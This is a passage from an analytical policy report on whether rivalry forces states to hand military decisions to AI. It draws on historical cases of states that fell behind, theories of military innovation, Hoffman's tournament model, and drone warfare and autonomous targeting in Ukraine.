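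The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the holdouts, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That might strengthen the expectation that a proper army keeps people in control, but it would do little for a country that mainly fears Russia. A treaty on weapons also might not cover the planning software in a headquarters, where outsiders have the most trouble seeing who decides.

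## What happened to states that fell behind in military modernization

A government that keeps people in charge of its forces while its rivals delegate to AI risks falling behind. No state has yet been behind in this way for long enough to show the consequences, so the closest evidence comes from states that failed to keep up with earlier military modernization.

Some states that fell behind ceased to exist. Others lost territory but stayed independent, as Denmark did in 1864, when its infantry still used muzzle-loading rifles and Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein. Some lost autonomy. They kept their own foreign ministries, but foreigners set their tariffs, collected some of their taxes or tried their own citizens on the weaker state's soil. In some countries the government fell, but the state survived under a new one. Many states that fell behind suffered no great harm, often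 because nobody attacked them.

### Why rulers may fear defeat more than their countries need to

Losing a province rarely destroys a state, but it can force leaders out of office. In March 1896 an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian one at Adwa. Italy itself was not under threat, but its prime minister, Francesco Crispi, resigned within two weeks. Ministers who expect to lose office after a defeat may feel pressure to adopt whatever they think will win, even if their country could easily survive losing.

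There is good evidence that defeat endangers leaders. *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, 1995) examines how long leaders stayed in office after their countries entered wars between 1816 and 1975. Defeat and heavy losses shortened leaders' time in office under every type of government. Long experience in power protected authoritarian rulers much more than democratic ones. Saddam Hussein, for example, had ruled Iraq for over ten years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He lost the war, crushed the uprisings that followed and stayed in power for another twelve years.

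*Success Breeds Success?* (2008) examines every election since the Second World War in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and India. Voters were far more likely to punish leaders for defeat, or reward them for victory, if the opposition had not supported the war. If the main parties had agreed about the war, its outcome was unlikely to affect the election. A government that wanted to keep officers in charge of targeting might therefore protect itself from blame for a defeat by getting the opposition to endorse that rule in advance, though nobody has tested this.

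These studies compare leaders who lost wars with leaders who won them, not laggards with adopters. Before fear for his job pushes a leader to delegate, he has to think that a war is likely during his own term and that delegating would improve his chances in it. Suppose he sees a 10 percent chance of war, delegation would raise his chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and defeat would add 40 points to his risk of losing office. Delegating then reduces that risk by

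0.10 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.004,

or 0.4 of a percentage point. If he is already at war, the same calculation gives 4 points, which is ten times as much but still modest.

Rulers can also lose power for modernizing. In 1807 the janissaries, the old Ottoman infantry corps, and their allies overthrew Sultan Selim III because he was building a new European-style army.

### Six older cases

Poland-Lithuania, one of the largest states in Europe, lacked money and soldiers rather than any particular weapon. A single deputy could block its parliament, which made it very hard to raise taxes, and a settlement of 1717 fixed the army at 24,000 men. Prussia, with a much smaller population, had nearly 200,000 by the 1780s. Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of Poland's territory in 1772, and the Poles then tried to catch up. In 1788 their parliament voted for an army of 100,000, and the constitution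 of 1791 abolished the single deputy's veto. Russia invaded the next year, partly to undo these reforms, and by 1795 the three neighbors had taken the rest. Trying to catch up can therefore be dangerous, because a hostile neighbor may prefer to attack before the reforms take effect.

Qing China fell behind during a long period with few major wars. Between the 1760s and the 1840s its government did hardly anything to modernize the army or navy, and in 1809 it had to turn to the British and Portuguese for help against pirates. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), British steamships and artillery easily beat Chinese forces. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to foreign trade and soon lost the right to set its own tariffs. Even then, China did not fear for its existence, and the historian Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* that the war was too small a shock to produce the reform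 the country needed.

By 1894 China had two German-built battleships larger than anything in the Japanese fleet. Japan won the war of 1894–95 anyway, with faster ships and quicker-firing guns, while most of China's southern warships stayed out of the fight. China lost Taiwan and had to pay Japan more than twice the Chinese government's annual revenue. The Qing dynasty fell in 1912, but China survived as a state.

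The Ottoman Empire was once ahead of its European rivals in several respects. *Introduction to volume III* of the Cambridge History of War (Parrott and Ágoston, 2025) states that European officers caught up with the best Middle Eastern and Asian armies in discipline and supply only in the later seventeenth century. A hundred years later, the Ottomans lacked both a reliable modern infantry and the revenue to pay for one. Russia defeated them in 1774 and annexed Crimea in 1783. By 1913 the empire had lost nearly all its land in Europe, and foreign creditors had been collecting some of its taxes since 1881. It broke up after the First World War, almost 150 years after the defeat of 1774. It lasted so long partly because Britain and France fought the Crimean War to keep Russia from taking its territory. The Correlates of War list treats modern Turkey as the same state, so whether the Ottoman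 state ceased to exist depends on the definition used.

Japan neglected its firearms for more than two centuries without suffering for it, until American warships arrived in 1853. As Parrott and Ágoston describe, the warlord Oda Nobunaga had used musketeers very effectively at Nagashino in 1575, with three loaders for every shooter, but such tactics fell out of use after Japan closed itself off from most foreigners. Under the treaties that followed the Americans' arrival, Japan lost control of its tariffs and the right to try foreigners in its own courts, and the shogun's government fell in 1868. Japan lost no home territory, however, and the new Meiji government built a modern army and navy, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911.

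Siam, now Thailand, also lacked an industrial army and did not modernize fast enough to fight a European power. It made trade concessions to Britain in 1855 without a war. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered its claims to Laos east of the Mekong. By 1909 it had given up more land to both France and Britain. Siam's heartland stayed independent because the two empires wanted a buffer between their colonies, and in 1896 they agreed to leave it alone. Siam was an exception to Fazal's finding that buffer states are more likely than other states to lose their independence.

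Ethiopia repelled one Italian invasion but was conquered in a second. Its soldiers had used some firearms since the sixteenth century but long relied mainly on spears and swords. By the Battle of Adwa in 1896, Emperor Menelik II had bought tens of thousands of modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and his army heavily outnumbered the Italians. Ethiopia kept its independence, though Italy held on to Eritrea. In 1935 Italy invaded again with hundreds of aircraft and poison gas, against which the Ethiopians had almost no defense, and it annexed the country in 1936. British and Ethiopian forces restored Emperor Haile Selassie five years later.

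### Iraq, Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh

In 1991 Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and thousands of tanks, but it lacked good night sights and an effective defense against aircraft with guided bombs. The American-led coalition drove it from Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq then lost control of much of its airspace and of the Kurdish north. Iraqi soldiers had also made mistakes that had little to do with technology, such as hiding tanks behind walls of loose sand that didn't stop shells and showed the enemy where the tanks were.

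Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh relied on old Soviet air defenses that could not cope with Azerbaijan's Turkish drones or its Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. In a 44-day war in autumn 2020, Azerbaijan won back most of the land that Armenians had held since the 1990s. In September 2023 it took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day, and more than 100,000 people, almost the entire Armenian population, fled. Azerbaijani troops also occupied some land inside Armenia's border, but Armenia remained independent. Its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had signed the 2020 ceasefire amid furious protests but won an election seven months later.

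Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh make a useful comparison because they fought the same enemy with closely linked armies and the same outdated equipment. They differed mainly in legal status. Other governments recognized Armenia's borders but regarded Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan, so Azerbaijan could take it with much less diplomatic risk. This fits Strang's finding that recognition protected states in the age of empire. Geography also mattered, since Azerbaijan had cut Nagorno-Karabakh's only road to Armenia months before the final attack.

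Remote pilots chose the targets for Azerbaijan's Turkish drones, so the Armenians' defeat in this war can't be explained by Azerbaijan handing control to machines while they kept it with people. Weak air defense contributed to the defeat, but Azerbaijan also had oil money, Turkish support and more than three times Armenia's population, and Russian peacekeepers did not stop its attack in 2023.

| Case | What it lacked | Main tests | What it lost | Did it survive? |
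|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland-Lithuania | Taxes, a large army | 1772–1795 | All its territory | No |
| Qing China | Steamships, modern artillery, later a unified command | 1839–1895 | Hong Kong, Taiwan, control of tariffs; later the dynasty | Yes |
| Ottoman Empire | Modern infantry, revenue | 1768–1918 | Nearly all its land outside Turkey, some control of taxes, the dynasty | As Turkey |
| Japan | Modern ships and guns | 1853–1868 | Control of tariffs, the shogun's government | Yes |
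| Siam | An industrial army and navy | 1893–1909 | Outlying territories | Yes |
| Ethiopia | In 1935, aircraft and protection from gas | 1896, 1935–1936 | Eritrea, then independence | Restored in 1941 |
| Iraq | Night sights, effective air defense | 1991 | Kuwait, control of the north and of airspace | Yes |
| Armenia | Air defense against drones | 2020–2023 | Some border land | Yes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Air defense against drones, recognition | 2020–2023 | Everything | No |

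Every laggard in the table lost something important, and all except Japan lost territory or control over it. But most of the recognized states survived. The size of the military gap does not explain which ones were eliminated. Siam was much further behind France than Poland was behind Prussia, yet only Poland was eliminated, because its three neighbors agreed to divide it while Siam's two neighbors agreed not to divide Siam.

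Most of these states also had more than one chance to adapt. China had more than fifty years between its defeat by Britain and its defeat by Japan, and Poland had twenty years between the first partition and the second. Japan used its time best. Nagorno-Karabakh had less than three years, during which it was cut off from most outside help.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Nine famous cases cannot show how risky it is to fall behind, because historians mostly write about lagging states that were attacked. If 20 out of 100 lagging states face a serious war and 12 of those suffer grave losses, the risk is 12 percent. But a book about those 12 and three that avoided such losses would suggest a risk of 80 percent. New Zealand scrapped its combat jets in 2001 and has lost no territory or autonomy as a result, so it does not appear in such books.

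The table also leaves out states that modernized and lost their independence anyway. Parrott and Ágoston cite the historian Kaushik Roy, who considers the muskets made in Punjab, in northwest India, at least as good as those of the British East India Company. The company annexed Punjab in 1849.

States that fell behind usually differed from their rivals in wealth and politics as well as in weapons. Poland had a small army because its political system could not raise the taxes for a larger one. When Britain and France attacked China in the late 1850s, the Qing were already fighting the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history. According to a Business Standard review, Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) attributes Europe's dominance in the nineteenth century partly to internal fractures in the Qing and Ottoman empires, and partly to the Europeans' belief that a proper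 nation needed an empire. In this report's terms, that belief is closer to socialization than to emulation.

Sharman objects more generally that people misread victories. He writes that victory and defeat come from "complex and varying combinations of factors", and that many of the most important factors, such as leadership and morale, are intangible (quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *The West was lucky to win*). Kling adds that in hindsight we tend to see the winner's choices as correct and the loser's as mistakes, and that some of these judgments may be wrong.

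Menelik had modern rifles at Adwa, but his victory also depended on Italian mistakes and timing. The Italians had advanced at night with poor maps, and their brigades lost contact with one another. Menelik's army was running short of food, so if the Italians had waited a little longer, he might have had to withdraw, and historians might now consider his rifles a waste of money.

Sharman argues that rulers outside Europe who copied Western armies often became easier to conquer, while opponents who fought irregularly gave the invaders more lasting trouble. He disputes the theory of a "military revolution", which holds that competition between European states produced gunpowder tactics and strong governments that then conquered much of the world. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined this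 revolution. Before industrialization, in his account, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful rulers.

Parrott and Ágoston support him in part, finding that no single improvement in guns between 1450 and 1850 made older weapons obsolete at once, as the machine gun later did. The Ming, who ruled China before the Qing, copied Western cannon but still relied on mounted archers against nomads, because archers worked better against fast-moving cavalry. Some early adopters wasted their money. Venice's galleass, a large galley with heavy guns, did impressive damage at Lepanto in 1571, but the Venetians soon abandoned it.

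The main exception was at sea, where from the mid-seventeenth century navies needed purpose-built warships with up to a hundred guns and dockyards to maintain them. Parrott and Ágoston judge that states that could not or would not pay for them were at a clear and permanent disadvantage.

Andrade gives more weight to the military gap, but he too rejects the idea that Europe was always ahead. In *An Accelerating Divergence?* (2011), he argues that China had its own military revolution in the 1300s. His book *The Gunpowder Age* describes rough parity between about 1550 and 1700, when Chinese forces with guns defeated both the Dutch and the Russians, although Europeans had better ships and fortresses. Clulow's *Finding the balance* sees a valuable middle ground in Andrade's *Lost Colony* (2011), which accepts that Europeans had a real technological advantage but argues that it was smaller than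 believers in the military revolution sometimes assume. On Andrade's account, China fell badly behind only after the mid-eighteenth century, when its armies had few serious opponents while Europeans kept fighting one another and then industrialized.

Andrade's explanation fits the First Opium War better. A British force fighting on the other side of the world defeated an empire of some 400 million people. Internal collapse cannot explain the defeat, because the Taiping rebellion began eight years after the war ended. Sharman's doubts are more convincing for 1894, when China had bought powerful ships but could not get its fleets to fight together. His evidence is strongest for the centuries before 1750, but every state in the table was tested after that, when gaps between armies were unusually wide. The cases are therefore poor evidence about a small gap, such as the one between two modern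 armies when one requires more human approval.

### What they imply for a state that keeps more human control

These states fell behind because they were short of ships, revenue, trained troops or air defenses, not because people made their decisions. People made decisions for the rivals that defeated them too. A state that has modern sensors, drones and planning software but still requires an officer to approve each strike gives up only the speed it would gain by removing the officer, so its position is unlike that of the Qing facing steamships. The cases give governments a strong reason to modernize their forces and the finances behind them, but almost no reason to stop requiring officers' approval.

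If that speed proved decisive, the cases suggest that a recognized state would probably lose something like a disputed province before its survival was at stake. How much it could safely risk would depend on its neighbors and friends. Siam survived despite falling behind because two empires wanted it to, whereas Nagorno-Karabakh depended on a Russian force that did not fight for it.

A state that is slow to delegate military decisions to AI may have an advantage that past laggards lacked. Officers who remain in command can notice when a system has misread a radar track or an old database, so their army may avoid some disasters that befall faster rivals. The Qing saved money by not having steamships but gained nothing else from it.

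Past cases could also understate the danger of falling behind. The Scholar's Stage, a blog on history and strategy, summarizes a working paper that compares China from 471 to 221 BC, Japan from 1467 to 1603, and Europe from 1453 to 1816. In all three, governments became more centralized and armies larger, while the number of states shrank. The paper argues that war eliminated states that had not reformed rather than causing reform, which often happened in peacetime and for economic or legal reasons. According to the paper, states today face different pressures. But if a large lead in military AI made conquest easy again, those periods would be a better guide than the survival of Siam or Iraq.

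With AI, states may also fall behind and catch up faster. China fell behind over decades and would have needed decades to catch up, because shipyards and officer corps take that long to build. Leading AI models change within months, so a rival might gain an advantage and use it before a slower government understood what was happening. But in an emergency, a government that already had suitable software could catch up quickly by dropping the requirement for human approval. It could prepare by testing its systems without officers in exercises while keeping officers in charge of real operations. Its neighbors could not see which arrangement was in force, so they might assume that it had already delegated the decisions.

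## Weak pressure in peacetime, strong pressure in war

An army at peace can keep a bad method for decades because no enemy is there to exploit it, but in war the same method may get soldiers killed by the next morning. The historian Williamson Murray writes in *Military Adaptation in War* (2011) that officers in peacetime have time to think a problem through but lack an opponent who adapts and tries to kill them. Officers in war have little time, but they can see the results of combat. Murray calls it a major "if" whether they learn from those results. Britain's air force, for example, failed to deal with the difficulty of finding targets, let alone hitting them, both before 1939 and in the first years of the Second World War.

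Most governments now deciding how much to delegate to AI are at peace. If the pressure to delegate comes mainly from combat, a rivalry without fighting will produce much less of it than the compulsion argument assumes.

### Rosen on innovation in peace and war

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argues that innovation is usually slower, later and less decisive in wartime than in peacetime, which seems to conflict with the view that pressure is weak in peacetime and strong in war. He defines a major innovation as a new way of fighting for one of the main branches of a force, or the creation of a new branch, and counts doing an accepted job better as only reform.

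In Rosen's account, peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers see that the world has changed and form a new idea of how to win. They then work out what tasks this requires and, above all, make sure officers who master those tasks get promoted. The US Navy developed carrier aviation this way between the world wars, using war games to explore a kind of battle nobody had yet fought.

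In wartime, officers first have to work out what to measure. The British army had tanks from 1916 but saw their full value only when it began to judge attacks by how many men it lost. American submarine crews changed their tactics quickly in the Second World War, largely because the navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones. But the navy was slow to understand how sinking merchant ships was affecting Japan's economy.

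The war in Ukraine has led some officers to reject Rosen's view. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues that Rosen described how fast industrial-age armies could innovate when they relied on central laboratories and long testing. Ukraine built a new branch, its Unmanned Systems Forces, within about two years of the full-scale invasion. Many of the ideas came from small units and volunteers, and senior leaders spread what worked.

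Zhuiko is right about speed, and a new branch counts as a major innovation by Rosen's definition. But Rosen also asked whether wartime innovations arrive in time to decide the war, and Ukraine's drones had not decided it by December 2026. Ukraine had also been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, so its army did not start from peacetime habits in 2022.

Murray's and Rosen's views are compatible if war puts strong pressure on armies but gives them little time for large changes. A better antenna or a better way to approach a trench brings quick benefits in combat. Letting software run a headquarters would be a major innovation in Rosen's sense, and he would expect it to take years and to depend on who gets promoted for it.

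### One war in Spain, six sets of lessons

Armies can draw different lessons from the same combat. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026) describes how differently six foreign armies interpreted the tank battles of the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union sent troops or advisers, while Britain, France and the United States only watched.

Tanks often did badly in the Spanish Civil War. The Spanish Republic sent its Soviet-built T-26s into battle in small groups, without enough support from infantry or artillery, and lost many of them. Germany's small Panzer I tanks also suffered heavy losses against T-26s. The Germans concluded that tanks had to fight alongside infantry, artillery and engineers, and that Germany needed heavier tanks. British officers saw that unsupported tanks were vulnerable, but inferred that tanks had limited use in attack. They hurried to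 buy an anti-tank gun and neglected the radios and organization that armored divisions would need. French attachés also noticed that the tanks in Spain lacked radios, but their superiors believed in slow, centrally controlled battles and considered fast armored attacks peculiar to civil war.

Countries that took part in the Spanish Civil War did not always learn from it. Soviet observers correctly reported that tanks scattered among the infantry achieved little. Then Stalin's purges killed Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the main advocate of large tank formations, and made his ideas dangerous to defend. In 1939 the Red Army broke up its large mechanized units and scattered its tanks among the infantry. Italy sent more than 80,000 soldiers, but it had no staff capable of analyzing their reports, and its forces repeated the same mistakes in 1940 and 1941.

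Searle confirms in *Ideology and Total War* that most military historians think Germany learned from the Spanish Civil War and the Soviet Union did not. But Germany learned less than this suggests, because the war mainly reinforced what its army already believed about tanks. The British and French could keep their own interpretation of the war until Germany attacked in 1940. A peacetime army that studies the use of AI in a foreign war could be just as confident in mistaken conclusions.

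### Hoffman's tournament

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) gives a formal account of when rivalry improves weapons. He asks why Europeans came to lead in gunpowder weapons, which the Chinese had invented. He argues that competition between European states, the usual explanation, is insufficient, because eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and rulers who quickly adopted new weapons, yet most of the innovations came from the West.

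In his model, two rulers can fight over a prize *P*, which might be land, trade or glory. A ruler who competes pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses how much effort *z* to put into winning, at a cost of *c* per unit. This cost is largely political, because taxpayers and nobles resist. His chance of winning is his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 can expect

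*P* · *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*.

Each ruler adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected winnings. For the two rulers, this means

*P* · *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁ and *P* · *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂.

Adding the two equations and rearranging gives the total effort:

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Now let ruler 2 be the one with the higher cost. Putting the total back into the first equation shows that he wins with probability *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and that his expected gain is *P* · [*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)]² − *b*. He competes only if this is not negative, which means

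*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

Suppose the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 5 and both rulers have a unit cost of 1. The threshold is 5 × 2² = 20, so both compete. Their total effort is 50, and each gains 20 on average. If ruler 2's unit cost rises to 4, the threshold becomes 5 × 5² = 125. He would lose 1 on average by competing, so he stays out and ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed.

Hoffman assumes that rulers improve their weapons by using them, so without fighting there is no improvement. Each unit of effort in war may yield an improvement, and both sides can copy the best one before the next round. Japan improved its firearms during its civil wars and stopped after the Tokugawa shoguns had defeated everyone else. Rivalry therefore drives innovation when two sides have similar costs, the prize is large and they keep fighting. Neither a single dominant power nor a much weaker one has much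 reason to try to improve.

But a weak state that faces invasion cannot simply stay out. Hoffman notes that a penalty for failing to defend the realm works like a lower fixed cost. If ruler 2 would lose 2 by giving in and 1 by fighting, he does better to fight.

| Case | Threshold for both to compete | Do both compete? | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unit costs are 1 | 20 | Yes | 50 |
| Ruler 2's unit cost is 4 | 125 | No | 0 |
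| Same, with a penalty of 2 for giving in | 75 | Yes | 20 |
| No penalty, but allies cut ruler 2's unit cost to 2 | 45 | Yes | 33 |

Ukraine resembles the last two cases combined. It would lose its independence by giving in, and its allies pay part of the cost of resisting. Most pairs of rivals today are in neither position, because they are not fighting.

Fighting also improves only the weapons that work against the current enemy. China was at war with foreign enemies for 56 percent of the years from 1500 to 1799, but only 3 percent excluding wars against nomads. Since the Chinese relied on archers against nomads, their many wars did little to improve their guns.

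The model fits early modern kings better than it fits AI. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* in The Montreal Review, a review of Hoffman's later book, notes that research kept military innovation going during an armed peace in the nineteenth century. AI companies likewise improve their systems whether or not anyone is at war. But they cannot test in an office whether a drone will recognize a tank under a camouflage net while someone jams its radio.

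### How long an advantage lasts in Ukraine

David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, told the Washington think tank CEPA that each side in Ukraine usually takes a few months, and sometimes only weeks, to counter the other's latest advantage in drones or jamming. When Russian vehicles used fog to hide from drones on the way into Pokrovsk, Ukraine fitted many more of its drones with thermal cameras, and the fog no longer hid them.

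*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) documents an example from the air war of 2026. Ukraine expanded its force of interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones in flight, and flew almost 55 percent more interceptor sorties in March than in February. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but Ukraine shot down so many that Russian attacks then declined. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that got through rose.

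By late September, Ukraine was stopping 55 percent of the jet drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. In early December, Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, put the figure at 77.4 percent, citing the Ukrainian General Staff. The share getting through had therefore fallen by about half. These are one side's figures, but they suggest that Ukraine took about half a year to remove much of Russia's advantage. Even so, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to Zoria.

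Jamming follows a similar pattern. Ukraine now has to jam satellite navigation as well as radio links, because many new Russian weapons guide themselves to their targets. Mukhina's *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) reported in September that Russia was about to fit drones with 20-element antennas that resist such jamming. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes a marked improvement in the bombs' accuracy over the year, which researchers attribute to better satellite navigation equipment.

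Biologists call such a race the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare* (Johnson, 2009) applies the idea to the Vietnam War. American forces killed more and more enemy soldiers between 1966 and 1968, but the number killed for each American death showed no clear trend, perhaps because both sides were adapting. In Ukraine, too, years of rapid improvement have brought neither side victory. Each side still has to keep adapting, because one that had stopped improving its air defenses in September would now let through about twice as many jet drones.

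Johnson also argues that weaker sides adapt faster because they are more varied and under greater pressure. The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Ukrainian units improvised more at first, but Harasym and colleagues blame their own country's leaders for failing to foresee the jet drones. Rehman describes how Russia's elite Rubicon drone units standardized good methods and spread them along the front, which a centralized army may do better.

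### What drones do without a pilot

Most of the small attack drones near the front are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers while watching live video through a headset. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, puts their price at $300 to $400 each. Ukraine made at most 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, and by early 2026 its factories could make more than 8 million a year.

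Jamming is most dangerous to these drones in the last few hundred meters, when the drone flies low, the signal weakens and the target may have its own jammer. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target and locks the camera onto it, and software then flies the drone into the target even if the link fails.

In the best-known estimate, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of each range, a unit needs between six and seven ordinary drones for one hit but fewer than two guided ones. If an ordinary drone costs $350, guidance lowers the cost per hit as long as it adds less than $1,400 to the price. These figures don't come from a controlled experiment, however. Better crews may have received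 the guided drones first, or crews may have used them against easier targets. The gain would also shrink if the enemy learned to confuse the cameras.

Software does more on other drones. In September, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and a Constant Link", 2026) that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that have autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that analysts suspect recent daytime attacks served to train such systems. The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since a drone with autonomous guidance can also navigate to a building that an officer picked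 days earlier.

| Use | What the software does | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack near the front | Follows a chosen target and flies the last stretch | Where to search, what to hit, when to attack |
| Long-range strike on a fixed site | Navigates, compares what it sees with stored images, corrects course | Which site to hit |
| Interception of a drone | Helps to track the drone and steer into it | Whether to launch, and at which drone |
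| The most autonomous Russian designs | Finds, selects and strikes a target | Which area to search, and whether to launch |

In the first three uses, the software takes over flying and aiming, but people still choose the target. Once a drone loses its link, though, it continues its attack, and the pilot can no longer turn it away if a civilian steps into view.

Headquarters in Ukraine use software mainly to see the battlefield and communicate. Zhuiko describes how Delta, a Ukrainian system, combines satellite images, drone video and reports from units on one map, so that a strike may come within minutes of finding a target. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute, describes networks that join robotic weapons, sensors and AI to human command. Neither describes software that decides where a brigade should attack.

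### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has also built something like a market inside its army. Since 2024, drone units have earned points by sending in video of their strikes, which officials check and score using a list of values. In 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points, and the government raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12. Units can spend their points in an online catalog, the Brave1 Market, where they choose among drones, jammers and other equipment from many manufacturers, and the state pays.

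Ukrainian crews can order a different drone if they receive a bad one, while in most armies supply officers decide what a unit needs and the crew can only complain. Units that hit more targets get more equipment, and manufacturers whose drones hit more targets get more orders. This meets Johnson's three conditions for selection, because drones and tactics vary, some do better than others, and units copy the successful ones. Nothing, including the weaker units, has to die out for this to work, so it takes weeks, while selection among states would take centuries.

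Waltz's comparison of states to firms works much better here. But the government still sets the point values, and they can mislead crews. A points list favors results that a camera can record, so a crew may neglect jamming or reconnaissance. Some Ukrainian soldiers have complained about crews striking vehicles already out of action to collect the points. Rosen would ask whether confirmed hits are the right measure at all. He recounts that after the Vietnam War an American officer insisted his army had never lost a battle there, and a North Vietnamese officer replied that this was true but irrelevant.

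The points could also spread delegation without any general ordering it. Crews earn the same points whether a person or a program chose the target, so if drones that picked their own targets produced more confirmed hits, crews would buy them. A strike on the wrong vehicle would earn nothing, but the crew would lose only a drone unless officials also deducted points. The government could slow the spread by changing the list, for example by awarding points only for strikes in which a named operator had chosen the target.

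### Whether the lessons reach armies at peace

Some armies whose own countries are at peace have found ways to learn directly from the war in Ukraine. North Korea sent roughly 15,000 soldiers to fight for Russia, and Rehman cites reports that about 3,000 have returned as instructors. He also finds growing evidence that China has sent observers and engineers. Western governments have learned a good deal by supplying and training Ukraine's forces and sharing intelligence with them. The Australian Army Research Centre, for instance, published a study of uncrewed systems based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers up to mid-2026.

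Rehman thinks Western analysts are repeating two mistakes that earlier analysts made about the Spanish Civil War. Some treat the war in Ukraine as a preview of all future war, and others dismiss it as a special case. Uncrewed systems reportedly account for more than 80 percent of the Russian targets that Ukraine destroys. But a war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea, where a drone with a range of 15 kilometers is of limited use, so an army could buy millions of small drones and still be poorly prepared for it.

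Slow procurement is another obstacle. If an advantage lasts six months and a ministry takes three years to buy a weapon, the weapon will be about six rounds of adaptation behind when it arrives. Copying Ukraine's habits, such as letting crews talk to manufacturers and changing software every few weeks, makes more sense, but these habits are hard to keep up without an enemy. Kollars, a political scientist who studies military innovation, points out that soldiers at the front have to adapt because nobody can fully predict what an adversary will do.

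Clark, Patt and Crone, also of the Hudson Institute, think armies can create some of this pressure without a war. They propose that American forces make small, calibrated moves against a rival, observe the response and learn which changes unsettle it. This might work for patrols or exercises. But a rival has good reason to hide its best response until a war, and moves meant to unsettle it could worsen the security dilemma.

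A government at peace can also wait for others to test autonomous weapons. The political scientist Matthew Tattar, in an interview with The Signal (2025), argues that armies copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefits of being first soon disappear. If he is right, a peacetime army loses little by waiting, provided it can copy the weapons quickly when it needs to. The United States has begun to reorganize parts of its forces around drones, but few armies have shown that they could change as fast as Ukraine's without being attacked first.

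### Flying, aiming and choosing targets

Armies in the war have clearly benefited from letting software fly and aim, but it is less clear that they benefit from letting it choose targets.

Jamming gives both sides a reason to build drones that can find targets by themselves, since a drone that loses its signal would otherwise circle until its battery runs out. But it also gives them a reason to use methods that leave the pilot in charge. Both armies fly drones that trail a long fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot sees clear video until impact. Russia's new antennas also counter jamming without delegating any decisions to the drone.

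Letting a drone choose its own targets also creates new risks. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, and a program could easily mistake one side's for the other's, while a pilot can often tell them apart from context. Soldiers can also build cheap decoys once they know which features the program uses to recognize targets.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies copy useful changes within months, so if letting drones select their own targets gave a large advantage, the practice should have spread by now. Terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target its pilot has chosen, has spread, but drones that select their own targets remain rare, although Ukraine reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U can do so. This suggests that such drones do not yet perform much better than piloted ones, at least near the front. Better image recognition could change that quickly, and both armies would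 then soon adopt them.

People are most likely to lose the choice of target next in air defense. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that jet drones are turning the war into a contest over reaction time. A propeller drone at 180 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers in five minutes, while a jet drone at 450 kilometers an hour needs only two. A person who has to spot the drone, choose an interceptor and steer it into place may soon be too slow. A mistake is also less likely to kill a civilian than in a strike on a road, because the target is a machine in the sky, as it is for a ship's Phalanx gun.

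Command decisions do not meet Sharman's condition of frequent feedback, even in a long war. Showing reliably that one method succeeds 60 percent of the time and another only 50 percent takes nearly 400 attempts with each. Ukraine's forces use thousands of drones a day, so they can compare two kinds of guidance within a week, but no army launches the hundreds of offensives it would need to compare two methods of command.

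## How nuclear deterrence weakens the pressure on great powers

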